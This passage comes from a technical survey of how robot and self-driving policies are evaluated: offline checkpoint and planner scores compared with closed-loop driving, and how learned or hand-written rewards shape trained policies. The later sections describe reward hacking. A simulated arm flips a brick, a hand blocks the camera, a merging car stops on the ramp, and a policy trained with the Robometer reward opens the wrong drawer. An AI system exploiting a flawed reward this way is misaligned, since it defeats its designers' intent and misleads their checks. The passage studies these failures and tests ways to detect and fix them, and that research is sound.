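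The chosen checkpoints were also better starting points for further improvement than the final ones. In one test, Sun and colleagues collected the same number of rollouts from each checkpoint, added the successful ones to the demonstrations, and trained a new policy. Starting from the chosen checkpoint gave success rates of 37% on threading and 56% on putting away a mug, compared with 32% and 50% from the final checkpoint. When reinforcement learning was used to learn corrections to a frozen policy, the chosen checkpoint gave better results on all five tasks, with either 200 or 500 demonstrations. When reinforcement learning could change the whole policy, the chosen checkpoint gave better results on four of the five.

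More coverage isn't always better. Sun and colleagues also tried much earlier checkpoints, which had broad coverage but a low success rate. These performed poorly at the start of reinforcement learning, and on some tasks they overtook the chosen checkpoint only after much more training. The best checkpoint to start from therefore depends on how much training the lab can run, which the rule doesn't take into account.

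The real-robot evidence is thin. On a pushing task with 680 training demonstrations, the rule selected epoch 46 of 200. Sun and colleagues ran that checkpoint and the final one five times from each of 20 starting states. The earlier checkpoint scored 10 points higher on pass@1 and 20 points higher on pass@5, and the pass@5 difference amounts to four starting states. The test didn't include further training of the policies.

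The off-manifold norm doesn't reflect the same trade-off if it is computed from one action per observation. On a simulated assembly task, Sun and colleagues compared the policy at epoch 400 with the policy at epoch 800, which had a slightly higher pass@1 but a lower pass@10. The norm was slightly better at epoch 800 when computed from a single action, but better at epoch 400 when computed from the best of two or more actions.

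### Methods and failures outside the recordings

All these scores use recorded successes as the standard. If every demonstrator grasped the ball from above, a policy that successfully scoops it up from the side would have a large error in the critical interval. Its error would probably exceed RACE's tolerance too, since the recorded grasps hardly differ, and would also be high under Sun and colleagues' rule. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. More varied demonstrations would help, but only with the methods they include.

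A policy can also score well and fail in a way that appears in no recording, like Cowling's arm that never left its rest pose. Critical Interval MSE would drop the frames in which the arm first moves, because they are far from any contact. RACE's tolerance could be very loose in those frames, because the demonstrator was sometimes still waiting and sometimes about to move in almost identical images. Sun and colleagues' rule averages over all observations, so the few in which the arm starts to move would barely affect the result. Comparing visited states, as Hussenot and colleagues did, would reveal this failure immediately, but it requires running the policy.

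## Driving scores compared with complete drives

Researchers have compared offline scores with closed-loop results for longer in driving than in most of robotics, because both are fairly easy to obtain. Cars record thousands of hours of human driving on ordinary trips, and researchers can score a planner, the program that decides where the car goes next, against those recordings. They can also have the planner drive whole routes in a simulator such as CARLA, which has offered towns with traffic and pedestrians since 2017.

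### Steering error and driving quality

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA. They varied the data, the network and the training procedure, then compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with its success on 25 trips in an unfamiliar town. The Pearson correlation between squared error and success rate was only 0.39 in magnitude. (Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line.) They included only the half of the models with better offline scores, which probably lowered the correlation, because models that did badly on both measures would have strengthened the trend.

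Two of the models had similar steering errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The first usually crashed because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and these mistakes were too brief to show in the average steering error.

Changing the recordings raised the correlation more than changing the error formula. Replacing squared error with absolute error raised it to 0.61, and counting how often the model confused left, right and straight ahead raised it to 0.65. Keeping squared error but adding images from cameras that faced 30 degrees to each side raised it to 0.77. Those images resemble what a car sees after it has strayed from the demonstrator's path, where its errors compound.

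### Stopped cars and brake lights

A year later, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) described a failure much like Cowling's motionless arm. In recordings, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped in the next frame. A network that receives the car's speed can therefore learn that zero speed means no throttle. On the road, the car stops and doesn't set off again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

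They trained the same network on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of trips that failed this way rose with the amount of data. The 10-hour policies drove best in most conditions. All the data came from one simulated town, so the extra hours mostly added similar examples. When they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, its success rate in an empty, unfamiliar town rose from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic there, it rose only from 13% to 24%, and some cars still failed to restart.

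de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave a more general account. Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action without causing it. Suppose the dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, and it will have a low error on held-out recordings too, because the light is on in those as well. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. Covering the dashboard takes information away and makes the driving better.

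de Haan and colleagues point to earlier driving results that fit this pattern. Giving a network the car's past positions improved its validation score from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better), but average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5 and human interventions from 1.3 to 2.9. The collision counts varied widely. Their own test on the video game *Pong* was better controlled. Printing the player's previous action on the screen lowered the validation loss, and the policy then scored worse in the game.

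*Pong* is an artificial case, but a policy that sees its own history can learn to repeat its previous action without any printed hint, a problem addressed in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, apart from the demanding option of querying the expert during rollouts, as DAgger does. The paper also mentions an earlier work that rejects the causal explanation and attributes the failures to the change in situations when the policy drives.

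### High scores without good driving

By 2023, many papers ranked planners by displacement error on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. Displacement error is the average distance between a planner's predicted positions and the human driver's actual positions, measured here over the next three seconds. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues trained a small network that received no camera images, only the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left". Its average error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD, two leading planners that used both camera images and the motion data.

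The score was easy to match partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where the car's current speed and heading nearly determine its path for the next three seconds. When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, its plans barely got worse. They also found that the network without a camera planned paths that crossed the edge of the road more often than UniAD's did, at 2.9% compared with 1.6%. None of these planners drove in the study, so the results are evidence against the score but don't measure how well the planners drive.

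*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports both open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, which turns recorded traffic into 15-second simulations. The open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress and comfort while the planner drives. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

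| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned changes after 2 seconds | 84 | 92 |

Without the hybrid, rho between the open-loop and closed-loop scores is −0.77, so planners with higher open-loop scores tended to drive worse. Dauner and colleagues built the hybrid by keeping the first two seconds of each PDM-Closed plan and letting a network adjust the rest. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, but the car drove exactly as before because the simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds.

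A planner can do well in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In the published results of the 2023 nuPlan challenge, the entry with the highest open-loop score (88) scored 82 and 85 in the two closed-loop tests.

### The NAVSIM formula

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced an offline score based on what would happen if the car followed its plan. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second plan. A simple simulation then moves the car along the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for one scene, called the PDM Score, is

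$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, ½ if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road surface. EP (ego progress) is the distance covered as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover. TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car keeps a safe margin, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. The benchmark averages the scores over all scenes, and papers usually multiply the result by 100.

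A collision with a pedestrian therefore scores 0. If nothing else goes wrong, a car that covers 80% of the possible distance scores 0.92, and a car that stands still when it could have driven on scores 7/12, or 0.58. A planner with the inertia problem would thus get more than half the points for such a scene, though it might never finish a full route.

The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes. A planner that holds its speed and heading scores 79% on the unfiltered recordings but 22% on the filtered ones, where human drivers score 95%. Leaving out easy scenes removes much of the advantage that Li and colleagues found for planners that ignore the road.

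### Eight planners on recordings and on routes

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the NAVSIM score predicts results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA with traffic that reacts to the car. Bench2Drive's Driving Score multiplies the percentage of each route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, then averages over the routes. A car that finishes a route but hits another vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 for that route.

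Wang and colleagues collected results from papers that introduced planners, such as *SafeDrive* (2026) and *Hydra-NeXt* (2025), rather than running any planners themselves. They found eight planners with complete figures on both benchmarks.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision avoidance (NC) | Progress (EP) | Driving Score | Routes completed without infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16% |
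| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60% |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Driving Score is 0.90. The correlation is 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for collision avoidance. All eight planners avoid collisions in at least 97.8% of scenes, so their scores on that measure differ little.

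Displacement error is a much worse predictor of the Driving Score. For seven planners with published errors, Wang and colleagues report a rho of −0.36 between the two, but the seven pairs they print give −0.14. Neither value is statistically significant, since the usual test requires a rho of at least about 0.79 in size with seven pairs. *Hydra-NeXt*, the source of those figures, also lists a variant of the planner TCP that Wang and colleagues left out. The variant has the same 1.70 m error as TCP but completes 26.8% of routes successfully instead of 7.7%. Adding it changes rho to about −0.42.

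The 0.90 correlation is also uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.98 for eight planners. The interval for collision avoidance is about −0.4 to 0.9, which includes the value for progress, so the ranking of the two components could easily change with more planners. Removing SafeDrive alone raises the correlation for collision avoidance to about 0.67. Wang and colleagues also propose a simpler score, NC × DAC × EP, which reaches 0.90, but adding DAC to EP does too. This suggests that eight planners are too few to choose between formulas.

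### Why SafeDrive dropped two places

SafeDrive has the best collision avoidance of the eight planners and ranks third on the NAVSIM score, but only fifth on full routes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution. On recordings, a planner that keeps well away from other cars earns high safety scores and loses few points for slow progress. On a full route, the same caution can make it miss gaps in traffic, incur penalties for driving too slowly, and run out of time.

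The explanation is plausible, but the data in *SafeDrive* gives it little support. SafeDrive's progress on NAVSIM is the third highest of the eight, above that of Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both beat it on full routes. *SafeDrive* reports using the standard Bench2Drive protocol, which records slow driving separately and leaves it out of the Driving Score. The paper also lists a 0.7 penalty for slowness among its scoring rules, so the penalty may have been included, but it doesn't report how often the penalty applied. The only failure it illustrates is a collision with a pedestrian getting out of a stopped vehicle. A count of SafeDrive's infractions by type would show whether slowness was the cause.

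The two tests may also have measured different policies. The SafeDrive team trained the planner separately for each benchmark, with three cameras and a four-second plan for NAVSIM but four cameras and a three-second plan for Bench2Drive. NAVSIM scores only Hydra-NeXt's planned path, while on Bench2Drive the car also uses a second network output that controls the steering, throttle and brake directly. The 0.90 is therefore a correlation between the scores of planner designs rather than of individual trained policies. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by taking planners trained only on NAVSIM and testing them without retraining in HUGSIM, a reactive simulator built from real images.

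Bench2Drive measures outcomes in simulation, and CARLA's computer-drawn streets and programmed traffic differ from real ones. A metric that predicts the Driving Score perfectly could still fail to predict performance on real roads. Repeated runs of one planner can also differ by about 5 points.

### Waymo's scaling result

The robotaxi company Waymo found a much more regular relation by holding the design fixed. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models of one architecture on about 447,000 hours of human driving and varied the computation spent on training. The loss fell smoothly as computation increased. They then adapted the models to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulations with a mixture of replayed and reactive traffic. The number of failed scenarios $\eta$ also fell smoothly, following

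$$\eta(C)=a\,C^{b}+K$$

where $C$ is the training computation, $b$ is negative, and $K$ is the number of failures that more computation would not remove. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar pattern with more data in another simulator, where improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes for behaviour cloning.

Some of this regularity comes from how Baniodeh and colleagues set up the test. A scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the outcome partly measures imitation, as the loss does. They also adjusted every planner to be about equally assertive before comparing them. That was sensible for studying scale, but it removed the difference between cautious and bold driving that might explain SafeDrive's result.

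More computation lowered both the loss and the failures, as added demonstrations did in Cowling's experiments. The relation therefore doesn't show that we can use loss to pick the better of two planners trained with the same computation. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo also didn't test whether the relation fails across architectures, although Wang and colleagues cite their paper for that claim. The Waymo researchers only suggest that differences in architecture, size and training objective could explain why earlier studies found no such relation.

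### When to trust an offline score

Keeping one architecture isn't enough to make an offline score reliable. The 2019 CARLA experiments also did this, and more data made the inertia problem worse. Waymo's researchers filtered recordings from several cities for variety, whereas the CARLA recordings covered one small town repeatedly. An offline score is probably safest when a lab is enlarging a planner it already understands, is using varied data, and has checked on some complete drives that the score and the driving improve together.

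Large gaps between different designs in a score like NAVSIM's seem to reflect differences on complete drives. UniAD and DriveSuprim are 10 points apart on NAVSIM and 37 points apart on full routes. Small gaps can be misleading. WoTE and Hydra-NeXt differ by 0.3 points on NAVSIM but by 12 on Bench2Drive, and SafeDrive beats both on NAVSIM but finishes between them on Bench2Drive. A lab could reasonably use the score to discard the weakest candidates, but it would need complete drives to choose among the rest.

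## Training experiments in which only the reward changes

A reward shapes a policy during training, unlike an offline score, which measures a finished policy. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers can train policies from the same starting policy, with the same optimiser and number of attempts, and change only the reward. They then count outcomes independently of the reward under test, for instance from object positions stored in a simulator. If the policies trained on one reward develop a fault and the others don't, the reward is the likely cause. Each reward needs several training runs, because runs with identical settings also differ by chance.

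The best-known early cases had no such control. They are single observations of a robot doing something its designers didn't want.

### Hand-written rewards and human judgements

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The simplest reward is 1 if the bricks end up stacked and 0 otherwise. But an arm that starts by moving at random will almost never stack anything, so it has little to learn from. Designers therefore often add shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for steps along the way, such as reaching the brick or lifting it.

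In an often-retold account of this project, one part of the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside. The arm flipped the brick upside down, which raised the underside by the brick's height without lifting or stacking.

People can also judge the robot's behaviour directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They trained a network $\hat r$ to assign rewards that explain the answers. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

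$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

People should prefer a clip with a total predicted reward of 2 to a clip with a total of 1 about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to increase the predicted reward. People needed to compare less than 1% of what the policy did.

Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons throughout training, because a policy can exploit weaknesses in a reward network that no longer changes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) recounts an example from this work, in which a *Pong* player learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. New comparisons can correct such behavior, but only if the person comparing the behavior can see that something is wrong. OpenAI described a robot in 2017 that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object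 and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan and colleagues studied bad rewards more systematically. They sort their nine hand-written rewards, five of which led to hacking, into three kinds:

- **Misweighting** means that the reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions. A reward for the ball arm might count both deliveries and collisions but charge too little for collisions.
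- **Ontological misspecification** means that the reward measures a different quantity from the one the designer cares about. Paying for closeness to the ball instead of delivery is an example.
- **Scope misspecification** means that the reward measures the right quantity in too few places or at too few times. For example, it might penalise collisions only where the front camera can see them.

In one experiment, a learned policy controlled a car joining a highway. The designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck.

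The true reward fell in one of the four misweighting cases, three of the four ontological cases and the only scope case. In four of these five cases it fell abruptly as the network grew, so results from smaller networks would have given little warning. The researchers list an underweighted penalty for jerky movement in an Atari game as harmless, but the true reward eventually fell when they trained for longer, so the count also depends on what they vary.

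The proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation in most cases, but reward hacking still occurred. A designer can therefore check that two rewards usually agree and still get a bad policy. The tests used traffic, an epidemic, the Atari game and insulin dosing, and none involved a robot arm.

### False positives in a success signal

Many robot rewards only indicate whether the task is done. Such rewards can produce false positives, which reward failures, or false negatives, which leave successes unrewarded. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the effects of these errors on a simulated arm that had to reach a target position. They randomly flipped a share of the correct rewards to create either false positives or false negatives. The arm still learned when a very large share of successes went unrewarded, but its performance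 fell sharply as false positives increased.

Part of the reason is that failure is much more common than success early in training. Suppose the arm is at the target in 2 of every 100 steps. On average, a 10% false-negative rate removes 0.2 of the 2 correct rewards, while a 10% false-positive rate adds 9.8 wrong ones, so about five in six rewards are false.

Random false positives or false negatives leave the target as the best place to be. At a 10% rate of either error, the average reward there is still 0.9 higher than anywhere else. The errors of a camera-based reward are usually less random. If it counts a ball held above the basket as delivered, it will do so nearly every time, and the best policy under that reward is to hold the ball there. A systematic false negative is less harmful if the reward still counts some other way of succeeding, since the policy can learn that way instead.

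### Rewards from camera images

A visual reward model scores a rollout from camera images and a written instruction, so engineers don't have to write a new reward for every task. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot videos. Each video had a human-checked score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). The best model was RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained for the purpose. Its scores were off by 0.665 levels on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 1.607 for the worst model. Newer general models have since replaced the ones in this comparison.

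Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers had to create examples of failure. They paired successful videos with instructions the videos don't satisfy, such as a video of a pepper going into a pot with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Without these examples, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

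They then used the model to train a real arm on two tasks, keeping the learning algorithm and starting policy the same. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was also more accurate than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, whose average error on the videos was 0.906. The comparison with the person is harder to interpret because the person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while both models gave scores from 1 to 5, so the form of the reward changed as well as its source. With 20 trials, the differences between RoboReward and the person could also be due to chance.

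In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out rollouts and the success of policies trained with it. They conclude that accuracy measured before training is a useful guide to how well the policy will do. But this accuracy is an average, and a model can do much worse on a particular robot. RoboReward 8B was the most accurate model overall, but its error on recordings of one two-armed robot was 1.394, about twice its average.

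A reward can also be inaccurate and still help. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate progress from a single frame on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 1. It chose the exact value 13.9% of the time, compared with 9.1% for random guessing. The labels are also rough, because they are based on the assumption that a later frame always shows more progress. Policies refined with this reward in simulation still succeeded more often than the starting policy, though less often than those trained on the simulator's own reward. Many small errors in a reward may matter less than one large error in a situation the policy can reach repeatedly.

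### Rising reward without any success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, without further training, to judge whether a simulated arm had assembled a nut. Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the arm never completed the task. The model often classified the task as complete too early, such as while the arm was still picking up the nut, and the policy learned to earn reward from these false positives.

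Their remedy rewrites the instruction instead of retraining the model. A second vision-language model looks at a few demonstrations and at the first model's mistakes, and proposes new wording. The procedure keeps the new wording if it raises

$$\text{true negative rate}+0.01\times\text{true positive rate}$$

Because the weight is small, avoiding false positives matters far more than catching every success. The experiment by Lin and colleagues is consistent with this. In the task of putting a can in its place, the original instruction gave false positives on 26.1% of unfinished clips and missed no successes. The revised instruction gave no false positives but caught only 68.8% of successes, and policies trained with it still succeeded more often.

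These rates come from the same three demonstrations that the procedure used to choose the wording. All three were successful, so their unfinished clips show an arm on its way to the right result, with no wrong objects or botched grasps. The revised instruction might do worse on those failures. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, policies trained with the revised instruction succeeded about as often as those trained with a hand-defined success test.

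Counting true successes immediately reveals the nut failure. A fault is harder to notice when the policy really improves at the task but also learns something else.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues found such a fault. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A rollout counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open, and as a wrong-drawer failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never received.

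Luo and colleagues started with a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations and improved it with reinforcement learning over 5,040 attempts per run. In five runs, the reward came from Robometer, a published visual reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of a rollout. In five control runs, the reward was true completion, measured as the distance the middle drawer had opened as a share of 54 mm. Three more runs used RoboReward-8B for the reward. The researchers then tested every final policy on the same 512 simulated starts.

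| Reward in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |

Training with the Robometer reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training with true completion as the reward raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-drawer failures. Wrong-drawer failures rose by at least 9 points in every Robometer run and by at most about 4 points in the true-completion runs. Three more runs with each reward on a second machine gave a similar result.

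The extra wrong-drawer failures replaced other failures, most of which made little progress with any drawer. Over all eight Robometer runs, other failures fell by 20 points, while success and wrong-drawer failures each rose by about half that amount. With true completion as the reward, other failures fell by 16 points and success rose by nearly as much.

Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy and three simulator-trained policies per reward on a physical arm, without further training. They built the cabinet to match the simulated one and gave each condition 120 trials, in mixed order. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training. The Robometer and completion policies differed by 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not.

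### Why the usual checks pass

One check to make before trusting Robometer is whether it scores successes higher than failures. Luo and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the starting policy's rollouts, the AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

That figure mixes two very different comparisons. Wrong-drawer failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, so

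$$0.850\approx 0.17\times 0.539+0.83\times 0.914$$

Robometer is good at telling a successful attempt from one in which the arm achieves nothing (0.914), but it does little better than chance when the arm opens a different drawer (0.539). The easy comparisons outnumber the hard ones, so the overall score obscures the poor performance on the hard ones.

Luo and colleagues also rescored stored rollouts with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell to nearly zero. When it was to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts that opened the middle one. Its scores seem to reflect that the task is to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction specifies.

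The other check is whether the success rate rises during training. It did, because successes and wrong-drawer failures both replaced failures that had scored much lower.

### How training reweights outcomes

A short calculation explains why both rise. Suppose the starting policy produces outcome $i$ with probability $q_i$, and the reward model gives that outcome $r_i$. Training chooses new probabilities $p_i$ that make the average reward high without moving too far from the start:

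$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_i p_i r_i-\beta\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy moves away from its starting behaviour. The temperature $\beta$ sets how heavily that counts, so a lower temperature means stronger optimisation. To find the best $p_i$, define

$$p_i^*=\frac{q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j q_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}$$

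Taking logarithms gives $r_i=\beta\ln(p_i^*/q_i)+\beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the objective makes the $q_i$ cancel, which leaves

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{p_i^*}$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the choice of $p_i$. The remaining sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if every $p_i$ equals $p_i^*$. The best new probabilities are therefore the old ones multiplied by $e^{r_i/\beta}$ and rescaled to add up to 1.

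For the drawer task, the mean Robometer scores were 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The mean over all rollouts was 0.32, so other failures must have averaged about 0.18. With a temperature of 0.5:

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward | $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.611 | 29% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.474 | 23% |
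| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.989 | 48% |

Success rises by 12 points and the wrong drawer by 9, which is close to what happened in training. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its reward is above the policy's average reward, here 0.32. Scoring the wrong drawer slightly below success is therefore not enough to stop it from becoming more common; its score would have to be below that average.

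This example treats the reward as constant within each class of outcome, but real scores vary. Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 starting rollouts individually, choosing the temperature that matched the rise in reward seen in training. This predicted an increase of 9.7 points for success, compared with 10.0 measured over eight runs, and 7.2 points for the wrong drawer, compared with 10.2 measured. The formula can only redistribute behaviour that the starting policy already shows, whereas training can also produce new behaviour. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

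The spread of scores matters most under strong optimisation, which favours whichever outcome has the highest individual scores. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise for an unchanged policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer would have noticed that drop in successes. With milder optimisation, successes and wrong-drawer failures both rise, so the fault is easier to miss.

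### A check before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's rollouts, so it gives a test that a lab can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on a fixed set of starting situations.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the proposed reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the rollouts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

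In Luo and colleagues' studies, this took between 120 and 512 rollouts, far fewer than the 5,040 in a training run. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the rollouts by watching the videos.

The fourth step requires some judgement, as a second task shows. A simulated robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target rather than some other failure. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted trouble only when the decoy was in that position.

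| Placement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before training | Wrong stacks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | More wrong stacks | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, with near-red and blue decoys in turn | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions, fixed before training, held. In the first placement, training on true success entirely eliminated the wrong stacks, so the fault again came from the reward. The third placement differs because Robometer could distinguish a blue cube from a red one. Training on both decoys taught the policy a single preference for the target's position, which also protected against wrong stacks when the decoy was nearly red.

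For the second placement, stacks of the decoy should be compared with stacks of the target, which averaged 0.73. Stacks of the decoy averaged 0.52, so a lab that compared them with the average for all rollouts, 0.34, would have wrongly predicted that they would increase. To use the check, a lab has to work out what a wrong outcome would replace, and this may be difficult on tasks with many possible mistakes.

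The prediction held in all nine main studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check also flagged Robometer on the real robot's videos, where its scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 across all rollouts. The check can only flag failures that someone has labeled and that the starting policy already produces.

### Putting the other objects back

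The policy earned reward by moving an object that the instruction didn't name, so Luo and colleagues removed that object's movement from the images. After each simulated rollout, they returned every unnamed object to its original position, left the robot and the named objects where they were, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames. If the instruction was to open the middle drawer and the robot had opened only the upper one, the new images showed an arm beside a closed middle drawer.

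This lowered the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. In the stacking placement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

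Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the re-rendering itself was not what fixed the problem. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward to any rollout that moved an unnamed object by more than 1 mm, did worse. Success on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 of 512 rollouts, because nearly all successful rollouts nudged another drawer slightly.

The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene, so a lab training directly on a real robot couldn't use it. It also wouldn't suit a task where the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't name, such as a box in front of the drawer.

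A success classifier trained on labelled rollouts may be more practical for robots outside a simulator. When training started from a different policy, using such a classifier as the only reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score produced no measurable further gain. Luo and colleagues trained the classifier on labels from the simulator, and labelling rollouts by hand would take more work.

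The evidence covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task was tested on a real arm. The partly open upper drawer was an easy target, so policies may go for the wrong object less often in other scenes. Learned rewards also don't always increase wrong-object failures. In the experiments with fixed noise sequences, these failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings.

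### Rewards that account for doubt

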